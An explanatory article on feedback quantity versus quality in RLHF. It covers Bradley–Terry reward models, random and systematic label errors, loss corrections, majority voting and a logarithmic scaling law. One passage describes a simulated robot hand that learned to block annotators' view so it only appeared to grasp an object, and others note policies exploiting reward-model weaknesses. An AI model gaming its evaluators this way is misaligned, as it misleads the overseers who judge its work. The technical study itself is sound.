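# Feedback quantity and feedback quality in learning from human preferences: when more comparisons stop helping

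## How comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when they can recognise the behaviour they want, such as a clear summary or a robot's backflip, but cannot write it down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), testing it on simulated robots and Atari video games. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model into a chatbot.

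Each judgment costs money, and people get some of them wrong. Whoever pays for feedback has to choose between more judgments and more reliable ones. That choice depends on how a single right or wrong judgment affects the system that learns from it.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects judgments and fits a second model to them, called the reward model, which can score any output. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the first model, called the policy.

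### From one choice to a score

A comparison, or preference label, is a single judgment of which output is better. The annotator who supplies it may be a crowd worker, an expert, a user or another AI model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, use a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on chatbots. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the dataset gains a row containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. The row doesn't include the reason for the choice. The chosen answer also isn't necessarily correct, since, as Lambert points out, one answer can be better than the other even when both are wrong.

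To turn such rows into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B). The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by one point, its chance is 73%, rising to 88% for a two-point lead and 98% for a four-point lead. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Because the prediction depends only on the gap between scores, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a reward model's score is meaningful only when compared with another score.

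Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices that annotators made. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose that, early in training, the model scores the rejected Zuma answer 0.8 and the chosen Ramaphosa answer 0.3. These scores give the annotator's choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.97. Raising the chosen score or lowering the rejected score reduces the loss, in both cases at a rate of one minus the probability, or 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.31, which brings the Ramaphosa answer up to 0.61 and the Zuma answer down to 0.49. The model now gives the annotator's choice a probability of 53%, and the loss is 0.63.

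If the annotator had clicked on the wrong answer, the same calculation would have pushed the scores further apart in the wrong direction, by 0.19 each. The row would not show that the click was a mistake. A wrong label also moves the scores most when the model is already confident in the better answer. If the model gives that answer a 95% chance of being chosen, a correct label moves each score by 0.05 times the step size and a wrong one by 0.95 times, nineteen times as far. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, so a wrong label hardly moves the scores when the model is very sure of the better answer.

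A real reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. All its scores depend on shared weights, so a training step on one comparison also changes the scores of other answers to other prompts. This is why a limited number of comparisons can guide a policy through outputs that nobody has judged, but it also means that a wrong label affects the scores of answers outside its own comparison.

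The policy then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Annotators take no part in this step. Because the reward model is imperfect, an unconstrained policy could drift towards outputs that exploit its weaknesses, so developers limit how far the policy may move from its starting point. They measure this distance by KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and call the permitted distance the divergence budget, K. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler alternative that doesn't change the policy. It generates N outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence for best-of-N sampling as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for N = 64.

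### Collecting once and collecting in a loop

In the simplest arrangement, developers collect all the comparisons at the start, fit the reward model once and train the policy against it. But the policy changes as it trains and begins to produce outputs unlike any the annotators saw.

Christiano and colleagues instead trained the policy and the reward model in a loop. The policy acted in the simulator, annotators compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. They also tried training without the loop, using perfect labels from a program. In Pong, some of the resulting policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

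With language models, the loop runs in batches. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers compare responses from freshly trained models and added the new comparisons to the old ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this cycle as roughly weekly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fitted their first reward model to 10,790 comparisons involving human-written summaries and samples from an early policy. Their later reward models learned from those comparisons plus new ones, some of which compared summaries by policies trained against the earlier reward models. Lambert reports a common belief that the best comparisons come from the current family of models, but adds that the evidence for it is not well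 documented.

A loop also needs a rule for query selection, which means choosing the pairs to send to annotators. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent out the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Measuring quantity and quality

Feedback quantity is usually measured by the number of comparisons, which can overstate how much information a dataset contains. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so their 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the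 comparisons within one ranking come from one person's reading of one prompt, and they overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and treated each as a separate data point, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

The number of distinct prompts is therefore a second measure. It can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons or much more slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so its datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons cover two to 1,000 prompts. The third measure is money, which lets a developer weigh quantity against quality, since the same sum can pay for new pairs, second opinions on old pairs or better-trained annotators. Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for one opinion per pair, to get as many labels as they could.

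The natural definition of feedback quality is the error rate ε, the share of comparisons in which the label favors the worse option. Measuring ε requires knowing which option is better, and there is no independent record of that for human annotators, so researchers use agreement between annotators as a substitute. In an experiment, they can instead treat a chosen score, called the gold reward, as the truth and count how often the labels match it.

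Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to their accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If two annotators err independently, each with probability ε on every pair, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)² + ε². An agreement rate of 73% then implies an error rate of about 16%. Without independence, the agreement rate implies very little about the error rate, because annotators who share a misconception agree on the wrong answer. Annotators may also disagree without either being mistaken because they want different things from a chatbot, a possibility that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses.

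In practice, annotators' accuracy is often measured by how much they agree with the people running the project. Stiennon and colleagues compared annotators' choices with the researchers' own, yet on one subset of summaries the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. When they discussed cases, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the disagreement was presumably due to oversight, though people may also give way when they discuss a case. Having the same annotators grade the finished policy does not solve the problem. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called that "perilous", because it shows that the policy has learned to please those annotators but not whether they were right.

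### Random and systematic errors

A tired annotator who means to click the answer on the left but clicks the one on the right has made a random error. The slip doesn't depend on what the answers contain, and the next one is as likely to favour the opposite kind of answer. If 10% of labels are wrong in this way, the better answer in any pair still wins 90% of the comparisons. With enough labels for that pair, the fitted gap between the two rewards settles at 2.2 points, which is the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives 90%. The errors lower the predicted probability that the better answer wins, but the model still ranks it higher.

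A systematic error pushes judgments in the same direction whenever annotators face the same kind of comparison. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which annotators watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and judged how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A hundred more annotators watching the same flat image would have had the same difficulty. If 70% of them prefer the fake grasp to a clumsy real one, more comparisons make the reward model more likely to rank the fake higher, and the gap between the two scores settles at 0.85 points in the fake's favour.

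### Scripted teachers and what they leave out

To measure how label errors affect training, an experimenter has to know which labels are wrong, and this requires a gold reward. Using one also avoids the cost of human labels. Gao and colleagues note that measuring small effects requires a very large number of labels, which are expensive to collect from people. They replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, recorded a preference for whichever answer it scored higher, and trained smaller reward models on these preferences. Aouad and colleagues did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model.

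For simulated robots, the stand-in for a person can be a short program, called a scripted teacher, that adds up the reward the simulator already computes over each clip. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a now-standard set of scripted teachers because testing algorithms on real people was too slow and perfect labels were unrealistic.

The teachers in Lee and colleagues' work choose between clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward gap multiplied by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows, its probability of choosing the better clip approaches 1. For clips one point apart, a teacher with β = 1 errs 27% of the time and one with β = 3 errs 5% of the time. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Unlike accidental misclicks, these errors are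 concentrated on close pairs, but they also average out, because the better clip is still more likely to be chosen on every pair. Aouad and colleagues divide by β instead of multiplying, so a larger β in their work means a noisier annotator. Their noisy annotator reversed 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons, which implies that many of the pairs were close.

| Teacher in B-Pref | What it does | Setting |
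|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always names the clip with more reward | β → ∞ |
| Noisy | Errs more often on closer pairs | β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses its answer at random | ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | Declines to judge two poor clips | Threshold on the better clip's reward |
| Undecided | Calls two similar clips equal | Threshold on the gap |

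The short-sighted teacher reduces the weight of a reward by 10% for every step that follows it, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for about a third as much as one at the end. It is the only one of the six that errs systematically, because it overrates any clip that finishes well. The skipping and undecided teachers sometimes withhold a verdict but never give a false one. The skipping teacher doesn't judge a pair if even the better clip earns less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the same length of time. The undecided teacher declares a tie if the two clips differ by less than that amount. Both thresholds therefore change with the policy. Lee and colleagues gave each teacher one flaw at a time to isolate its effect.

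All of these stand-ins answer according to a definite reward, but people may not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having a preference, or form one on the spot from cues in how the question was posed. Gao and colleagues identify a related gap as the main limitation of their set-up, which captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

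Christiano and colleagues compared labels from people with labels from a perfect scripted teacher on the same tasks. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. The researchers suspected that the shortfall came from labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which labels arrived. No scripted teacher in B-Pref imitates that uneven pace. On one task, a four-legged walking robot, people did clearly better than the scripted teacher, apparently because they were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. Each human result came from a single training run.

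## How many extra comparisons make up for random errors

Random errors average out, so a developer can make up for them by collecting more comparisons. The number of extra comparisons needed rises slowly while errors are rare and steeply as errors approach half of all labels.

Suppose two summaries are so close in quality that careful annotators choose the better one only 55% of the time. Now suppose that slips reverse 20% of the labels at random. The better summary gets 44% of the votes from annotators who prefer it and record their choice correctly (0.55 × 0.8), plus 9% from annotators who prefer the other one and slip (0.45 × 0.2). Its share is now 53%, so its lead over an even split has shrunk from five points to three. In general, if careful annotators choose the better option with probability p, and slips reverse a share ε of the labels, the better option's share of the votes is

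q = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

Here ε covers only slips, not cases in which a careful annotator would also have chosen the worse summary. Slips multiply the better summary's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, so an ε of 0.2 cuts a five-point lead to three points. They barely change the scatter of the votes, because votes on such a close pair were already almost evenly split. With n votes, the standard error of the better summary's share is about 0.5/√n. A five-point lead is twice the standard error after 400 votes, but a three-point lead needs about 1,100 votes to reach that level. That is 2.8 times as many, or 1/(1 − 2ε)².

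| Error rate ε | Share of the lead that remains | Comparisons needed to match one without errors | Information per label (bits) | Labels needed per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 0.007 | 138 |

At a 30% error rate, 1,000 comparisons are worth 160 error-free ones. Better training helps most with the least accurate annotators. Reducing the error rate from 40% to 30% makes each comparison four times as valuable, while reducing it from 20% to 10% makes each one 1.8 times as valuable.

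A developer can also estimate the value of a comparison, relative to an error-free one, from how often annotators agree. If annotators err independently with the same probability ε on every pair, that value, (1 − 2ε)², equals twice their agreement rate minus one. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 73% of the time, so under these assumptions each of their comparisons would be worth 0.46 of an error-free one.

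A better way of fitting the reward model can't remove the need for extra comparisons. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, studied labels that a program reverses at a known rate ε, so that nobody can tell from a single label what the labeler preferred. Their reward model is a weighted sum of d fixed features. They proved that, with n comparisons, no method can bring the squared error in the weights below a constant times d/n, multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − 2ε)². They also built a method whose error scales the same way.

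For pairs that are further apart, the rule gives only a minimum. Suppose careful annotators choose the better option 90% of the time. With 10% slips, measuring the size of the gap to the same precision takes 2.6 times as many comparisons, rather than the 1.6 times the rule gives, because careful annotators mostly agree on such a pair and the slips add variation. It is still easy to tell which option is better, since the better one gets 82% of the votes.

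### Information per label

The last two columns of the table come from information theory. The entropy H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) measures the uncertainty about whether a label is wrong. If a question has two equally likely answers, a label therefore carries 1 − H(ε) bits of information about which is correct.

By this measure, a 10% error rate destroys 47% of a label's value, compared with 36% under the squared rule. The loss is larger because the information measure treats an error-free label as certain, and even rare errors remove that certainty. The squared rule is based on a close pair, on which even careful annotators are divided, so a few errors add little to the existing doubt. As ε approaches 50%, 1 − H(ε) comes close to 0.72 × (1 − 2ε)², so the number of labels needed per bit approaches about 1.4 times the figure from the squared rule.

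The squared rule is the more useful of the two for planning a feedback budget, because preference datasets contain many close pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula treats every choice as partly random.

### Right on average, but distorted

The formula for q also shows that the better option keeps its majority at any error rate below one half, since q is above 50% whenever p is. In principle, this is enough to train a better policy. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model ranks all outputs correctly, the policy that best trades off the model's scores against distance from the starting policy will earn more true reward than the starting policy, even if the scores themselves are wrong. The new policy may still fall well short of the best one available.

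However, even when most labels for every pair favor the better output, the fitted model can still put some outputs in the wrong order. Random errors shrink wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones. At a 10% error rate, a true gap of one point looks like 0.78 points, a gap of two looks like 1.42 and a gap of four looks like 2.05. A reward model gives each output a single score, so it can't match all of these gaps at once, because two gaps of two now add up to 2.84 rather than 2.05.

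Suppose answers A, B and M are 4, 3.8 and 2 points better than a poor answer X. Annotators compare only A with X, B with M, and M with X, and every error in their labels is random. A reward model fitted to these labels scores A 2.05 points above X. It scores B 1.30 points above M and M 1.42 points above X, which puts B 2.72 points above X. The model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better. More comparisons of the same three pairs would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Direct comparisons of A with B would pull the scores back towards the right order, so it matters which pairs the annotators see.

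Assuming the same error rate for every pair is a simplification. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the share of correct labels depends on both the annotator's ability and how much the two answers differ in quality. The annotators in its analysis make errors in the same way as the noisy teacher in B-Pref, with β measuring their ability. These errors do less harm to the reward model because they shrink every gap by the same factor, so A stays ahead of B. But on close pairs, halving β halves the lead, which quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The paper also suggests asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts because, under its assumptions, such answers differ more in quality on average and annotators make fewer mistakes.

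### Correcting for a known error rate

If the developer knows the error rate, a change to the training loss can remove the distortion. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked this out for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats an output's score as the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to produce it, and then applies the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model. The corrected loss for one comparison is

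[(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At a 40% error rate, the weights are 3 and −2. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance that the truly better answer is chosen. The ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is right and 1.61 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is 3 × 0.22 − 2 × 1.61 = −2.55 for a right label and 3 × 1.61 − 2 × 0.22 = 4.38 for a wrong one. Since 60% of labels are right, the corrected loss averages 0.22, which equals the ordinary loss for a right label. This equality holds for any prediction and any error rate below one half.

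The correction makes the loss vary more from label to label. In the example, the corrected loss differs by almost seven points between a right label and a wrong one, while the ordinary loss differs by 1.4. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, criticised an earlier loss of this type because its weights become unstably large as the error rate nears 50%. At an error rate of 45%, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5.

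Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, with n comparisons and d parameters, the shortfall in true reward between the trained policy and the best one is at most of order

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

To keep this bound constant as ε rises, the developer has to multiply n by 1/(1 − 2ε)². At 40% errors, that means about 25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels, even though the correction removes the distortion. The guarantee holds only if the error rate is known, errors are equally likely on every pair, the starting policy's outputs cover all the features that matter, and the policy is log-linear, which for a language model means training only the last layer. For a full neural network, the proven bound on the error in the parameters doesn't shrink to zero however much data there is.

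In practice, the researchers chose ε by trying several values and checking the results on held-out data. In their main test, GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. They trained on 10,000 comparisons, each reversed with a probability of 40%.

| Training method | Clean labels | 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 40% reversed, smoothed loss | 40% reversed, corrected loss |
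|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The numbers are average gold rewards at the end of training. The smoothed loss is an older remedy that adds the reversed term instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident. It helped in one case and hurt in the other.

By the squared rule, those 10,000 comparisons were only as informative as about 400 clean ones, yet corrected DPO matched the result from clean data, probably because the task is easy. The researchers had also discarded pairs with nearly equal gold rewards, which left few close pairs. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the correction had a smaller advantage. Ordinary DPO improved the win rate of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters by 46%, and DPO with the correction set to a 10% error rate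 improved it by 51%.

Nishimori and colleagues don't need to know ε because they use a loss whose values for a label and its reverse add up to a constant, C. If the average loss on clean labels is R, random errors change it to (1 − ε)R + ε(C − R), which equals (1 − 2ε)R + εC. The model with the lowest loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones, for any error rate below one half. However, such a loss gives little information about the size of a gap. With the sigmoid loss, for example, the best fit to any pair with a clear majority is the widest gap the model can produce.

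Their analysis also covers annotators who favour one side of the screen. Suppose the left-hand answer is better in 80% of pairs, and an annotator always picks it in those pairs but also wrongly picks it in half of the rest. The annotator is then wrong in 10% of all pairs, and these errors have the same effect on the expected loss as 10% random errors, because a reward model gives an answer the same score on either side.

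### A second opinion or a new pair

A developer can also pay several people to judge the same pair and keep the majority verdict, instead of correcting the loss. If three annotators err independently 30% of the time, the majority is wrong when all three err (probability 0.027) or exactly two do (0.189), so the error rate falls to 21.6%. By the squared rule, the majority label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.216)², or 0.32 of an error-free comparison, whereas single votes on three different pairs would together be worth 3 × 0.16 = 0.48.

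| Error rate | Error rate of a majority of three | Value of three votes on one pair | Value of three votes on new pairs | Cost of a new pair at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.89 | 1.92 | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 10.4% | 0.63 | 1.08 | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.7 labels |

If new pairs are free, collecting votes on them is better than collecting more votes on the same pair, at every error rate. A majority vote discards the difference between a unanimous verdict and a split one. Keeping all three votes recovers some of that information, but it still concerns only one pair of outputs. It therefore makes sense that Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one opinion per pair, because generating new outputs with a language model costs much less than having a person read them.

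This changes when new pairs are expensive to prepare. The last column gives the cost of preparing a pair, measured in labels, at which both options are equally good value for money. At a 30% error rate, repeating labels is better value if preparing a pair costs more than a label, which could happen if the outputs are physical robot trials or texts by professional writers.

Experiments on image classification support labelling new examples over relabelling old ones. Khetan and colleagues fixed the total number of labels and varied how many each image received. They estimated each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the predictions of the model in training, and gave reliable workers more weight. Under their error bound, one label per image is the better choice if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, one label was best even with much less accurate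 workers. It was also best with real crowd labels when the total was fixed at 35,000.

The result depended on identifying the reliable workers. In one test, only 20% of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest answered at random. A standard method, which judges workers by how often they agree with each other, did better as labels per image rose from one to five. With one label per image, there was no agreement to measure. Developers of reward models can't judge workers this way either if they don't record who supplied each comparison.

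Labelling the same examples again also helps when new ones run out. *ActiveLab* (2023) started with 500 labelled examples from a robot-navigation dataset and had only 1,500 more to label. An algorithm chose between labelling a new example and getting another opinion on an old one. Second opinions helped more as annotators became less accurate, and appeared vital above a 20% error rate. A company with few real user prompts on a specialised subject is in a similar position.

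If a developer does pay to have labels rechecked, choosing the ones that look wrong works better than choosing at random, according to *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026). The paper also argues that asking one annotator again can replace asking several. This holds only if the annotator's second answer is independent of the first, which is plausible for a misclick but not for a misunderstanding.

Labeling a small sample of pairs more than once is useful in any case, because agreement between the repeated labels gives an estimate of ε. The corrected loss requires this estimate, and a dataset with one label per pair can't provide it.

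### What language reward models tolerate

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a reward model learns when some of its labels are random. The researchers used HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators rate the difference between two answers on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They replaced some of the ratings with random draws from the scale, then trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the altered data. They tested the model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing would score about 0.5.

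| Ratings replaced | Equivalent error rate | Value in original ratings | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8,700 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 4,900 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 25% | 2,200 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 540 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.532 |

The two middle columns apply the squared rule to the dataset's roughly 8,700 training comparisons. An arbitrary rating can still be right, since three of the seven possible draws point in the right direction, three in the wrong direction and one is a tie. Replacing half the ratings with arbitrary ones therefore halves the signal, just as a 25% error rate does. By the squared rule, this removes three-quarters of the dataset's value, yet accuracy fell by less than nine points. With 75% of the ratings replaced, the data had lost about 94% of its value by the same rule, and the model still scored 0.722.

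The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. In a parallel test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings one step up or down the scale. Accuracy was 0.808 when they moved 75% of the ratings and 0.846 when they moved all of them. Moving more ratings should not improve accuracy, so differences of about four points can arise by chance. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 is about that size, while the drop from 0.843 to 0.757 is about twice as large. One-step moves reduced accuracy only slightly overall, presumably because they can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The effect of arbitrary ratings also varied by subject. When they replaced half the ratings, accuracy fell only from 0.897 to 0.878 on safety questions, but from 0.728 to 0.636 on difficult chat questions.

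These results come from a loss function designed for graded ratings. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found similar tolerance with ordinary two-way labels in an earlier study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They reversed labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Performance changed little until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

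Those percentages overstate how well the models did, because guessing alone gets half the answers right. If a model's best accuracy is 70% and it keeps 79% of that, it is right 55% of the time. The datasets also contained errors before the researchers added any. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, reversing 30% of all labels at random brings the share of wrong labels to 40%. The original errors may explain why three of the four models lost the most accuracy on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of that dataset's labels are wrong.

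Accuracy can also hide the effect of random errors, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that as they reversed more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most answers stayed in the right order. A policy trains on the scores themselves, so smaller gaps between scores give it a weaker push towards better outputs, even if the reward model's accuracy hasn't changed.

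A model can tolerate more label errors when it distinguishes good answers from bad ones more clearly. Im and Li analysed ordinary losses, which do not correct for label errors. They found that when good and bad answers are hard to tell apart, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. When the model's internal representations of good and bad answers are far apart, accuracy stays close to perfect until the error rate is high. They confirmed the pattern on three Llama models by reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The model already trained to follow instructions separated the answers most clearly and was the most robust to errors, while the smallest model did worst on both.

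The trained policy's performance follows a similar curve. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At a 45% error rate, the policy still won more than half of its comparisons. With completely random labels, it won fewer than half, so training on them made the policy worse.

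The squared rule produces a curve of this shape if each doubling of the data improves performance by about the same amount. A 10% error rate then lowers performance as much as losing 0.6 doublings of data. The equivalent loss is 2.6 doublings at 30%, 4.6 at 40% and 6.6 at 45%. On a large dataset, where another doubling adds little, a developer may hardly notice the loss of the first few doublings.

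## Why returns shrink even when every comparison is correct

On a large dataset, another doubling adds little even when every label is right. Comparisons help a policy find the best of the answers it might give, and the best of 20,000 answers is only slightly better than the best of 10,000. Aouad and colleagues turned this observation into a scaling law. The most true reward that a policy can gain over its starting point grows in proportion to

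√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence budget and log is the natural logarithm. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

### The best of many draws

Suppose people's heights follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation σ of 7 cm. The tallest of 100 people chosen at random is on average about 18 cm above the mean, and the tallest of 10,000 is about 27 cm above it. Sampling a hundred times as many people adds only 9 cm because very tall people are rare. In general, the best of n Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n) on average.

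Aouad and colleagues treat answers in the same way. Each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers suitable, so a higher p means that one comparison helps with more prompts. The developer chooses M pairs before seeing any labels. The gain is the policy's average gold reward minus that of the starting policy, which picks answers without knowing their rewards. The researchers proved that no policy can gain more than

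σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part of the proof about the data starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so picking an answer outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than always picking the best compared answer that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared answers suit the prompt. The policy can also fall back on an average answer with a gain of zero, so it has at most 1 + 2pM options on average.

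Call the gain of the best option Z, and take any positive number t. Then e^(tZ) is no larger than the sum of e^(t × gain) over all the options, because the sum includes the best one. For a Gaussian gain, e^(t × gain) averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the whole sum averages at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

expected gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument doesn't depend on how the developer fits the reward model, so the limit applies to every fitting method.

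The rest of the proof uses the divergence budget. Under the starting policy, e^(t × gain) averages at most e^(t²σ²/2), since that policy chooses without regard to gain. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence between the two policies plus the logarithm of the average of the quantity's exponential under the starting policy. Applying this to t × gain gives t × expected gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ then gives expected gain ≤ σ√(2K).

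A divergence budget of K lets a policy concentrate on roughly the best one in e^K of the answers it would otherwise give. At K = 2, that is about one answer in seven, and the gain can't exceed 2σ however many comparisons the developer buys.

The table gives the limit from the data for σ = 1 and p = 0.01. It also gives the divergence budget at which the two limits are equal and the number of answers best-of-N sampling needs to use up that budget.

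| Comparisons | Largest possible gain | Matching K | Matching N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 5.3 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 | 54,000 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by 0.64. The next 900,000 comparisons raise it by only 0.55.

Real gains can fall far below these limits. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once to show that the law's form is achievable. With 100,000 correct comparisons, this produces a complete ranking of 447 answers. At p = 0.01, only four or five of those suit a typical prompt, and the best of them is about one standard deviation above the mean, while the limit is 3.90. The proven upper and lower bounds come within a factor of √2 of each other only when K and p√M are both very large, so the law is a better guide to how the gain grows than to its size.

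Comparing every pair is also unnecessary when labels are correct. A sorting algorithm, which chooses each comparison based on earlier results, could rank the same 447 answers with fewer than 4,000 comparisons. The law doesn't apply to comparisons chosen this way.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used their 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they used each reward model to pick the best of N answers for many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward across those values. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning that gives higher-scoring answers more weight.

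They then fitted four curves to the results from ten dataset sizes. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains.

| Reward model, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, correct labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
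| 4B, correct labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

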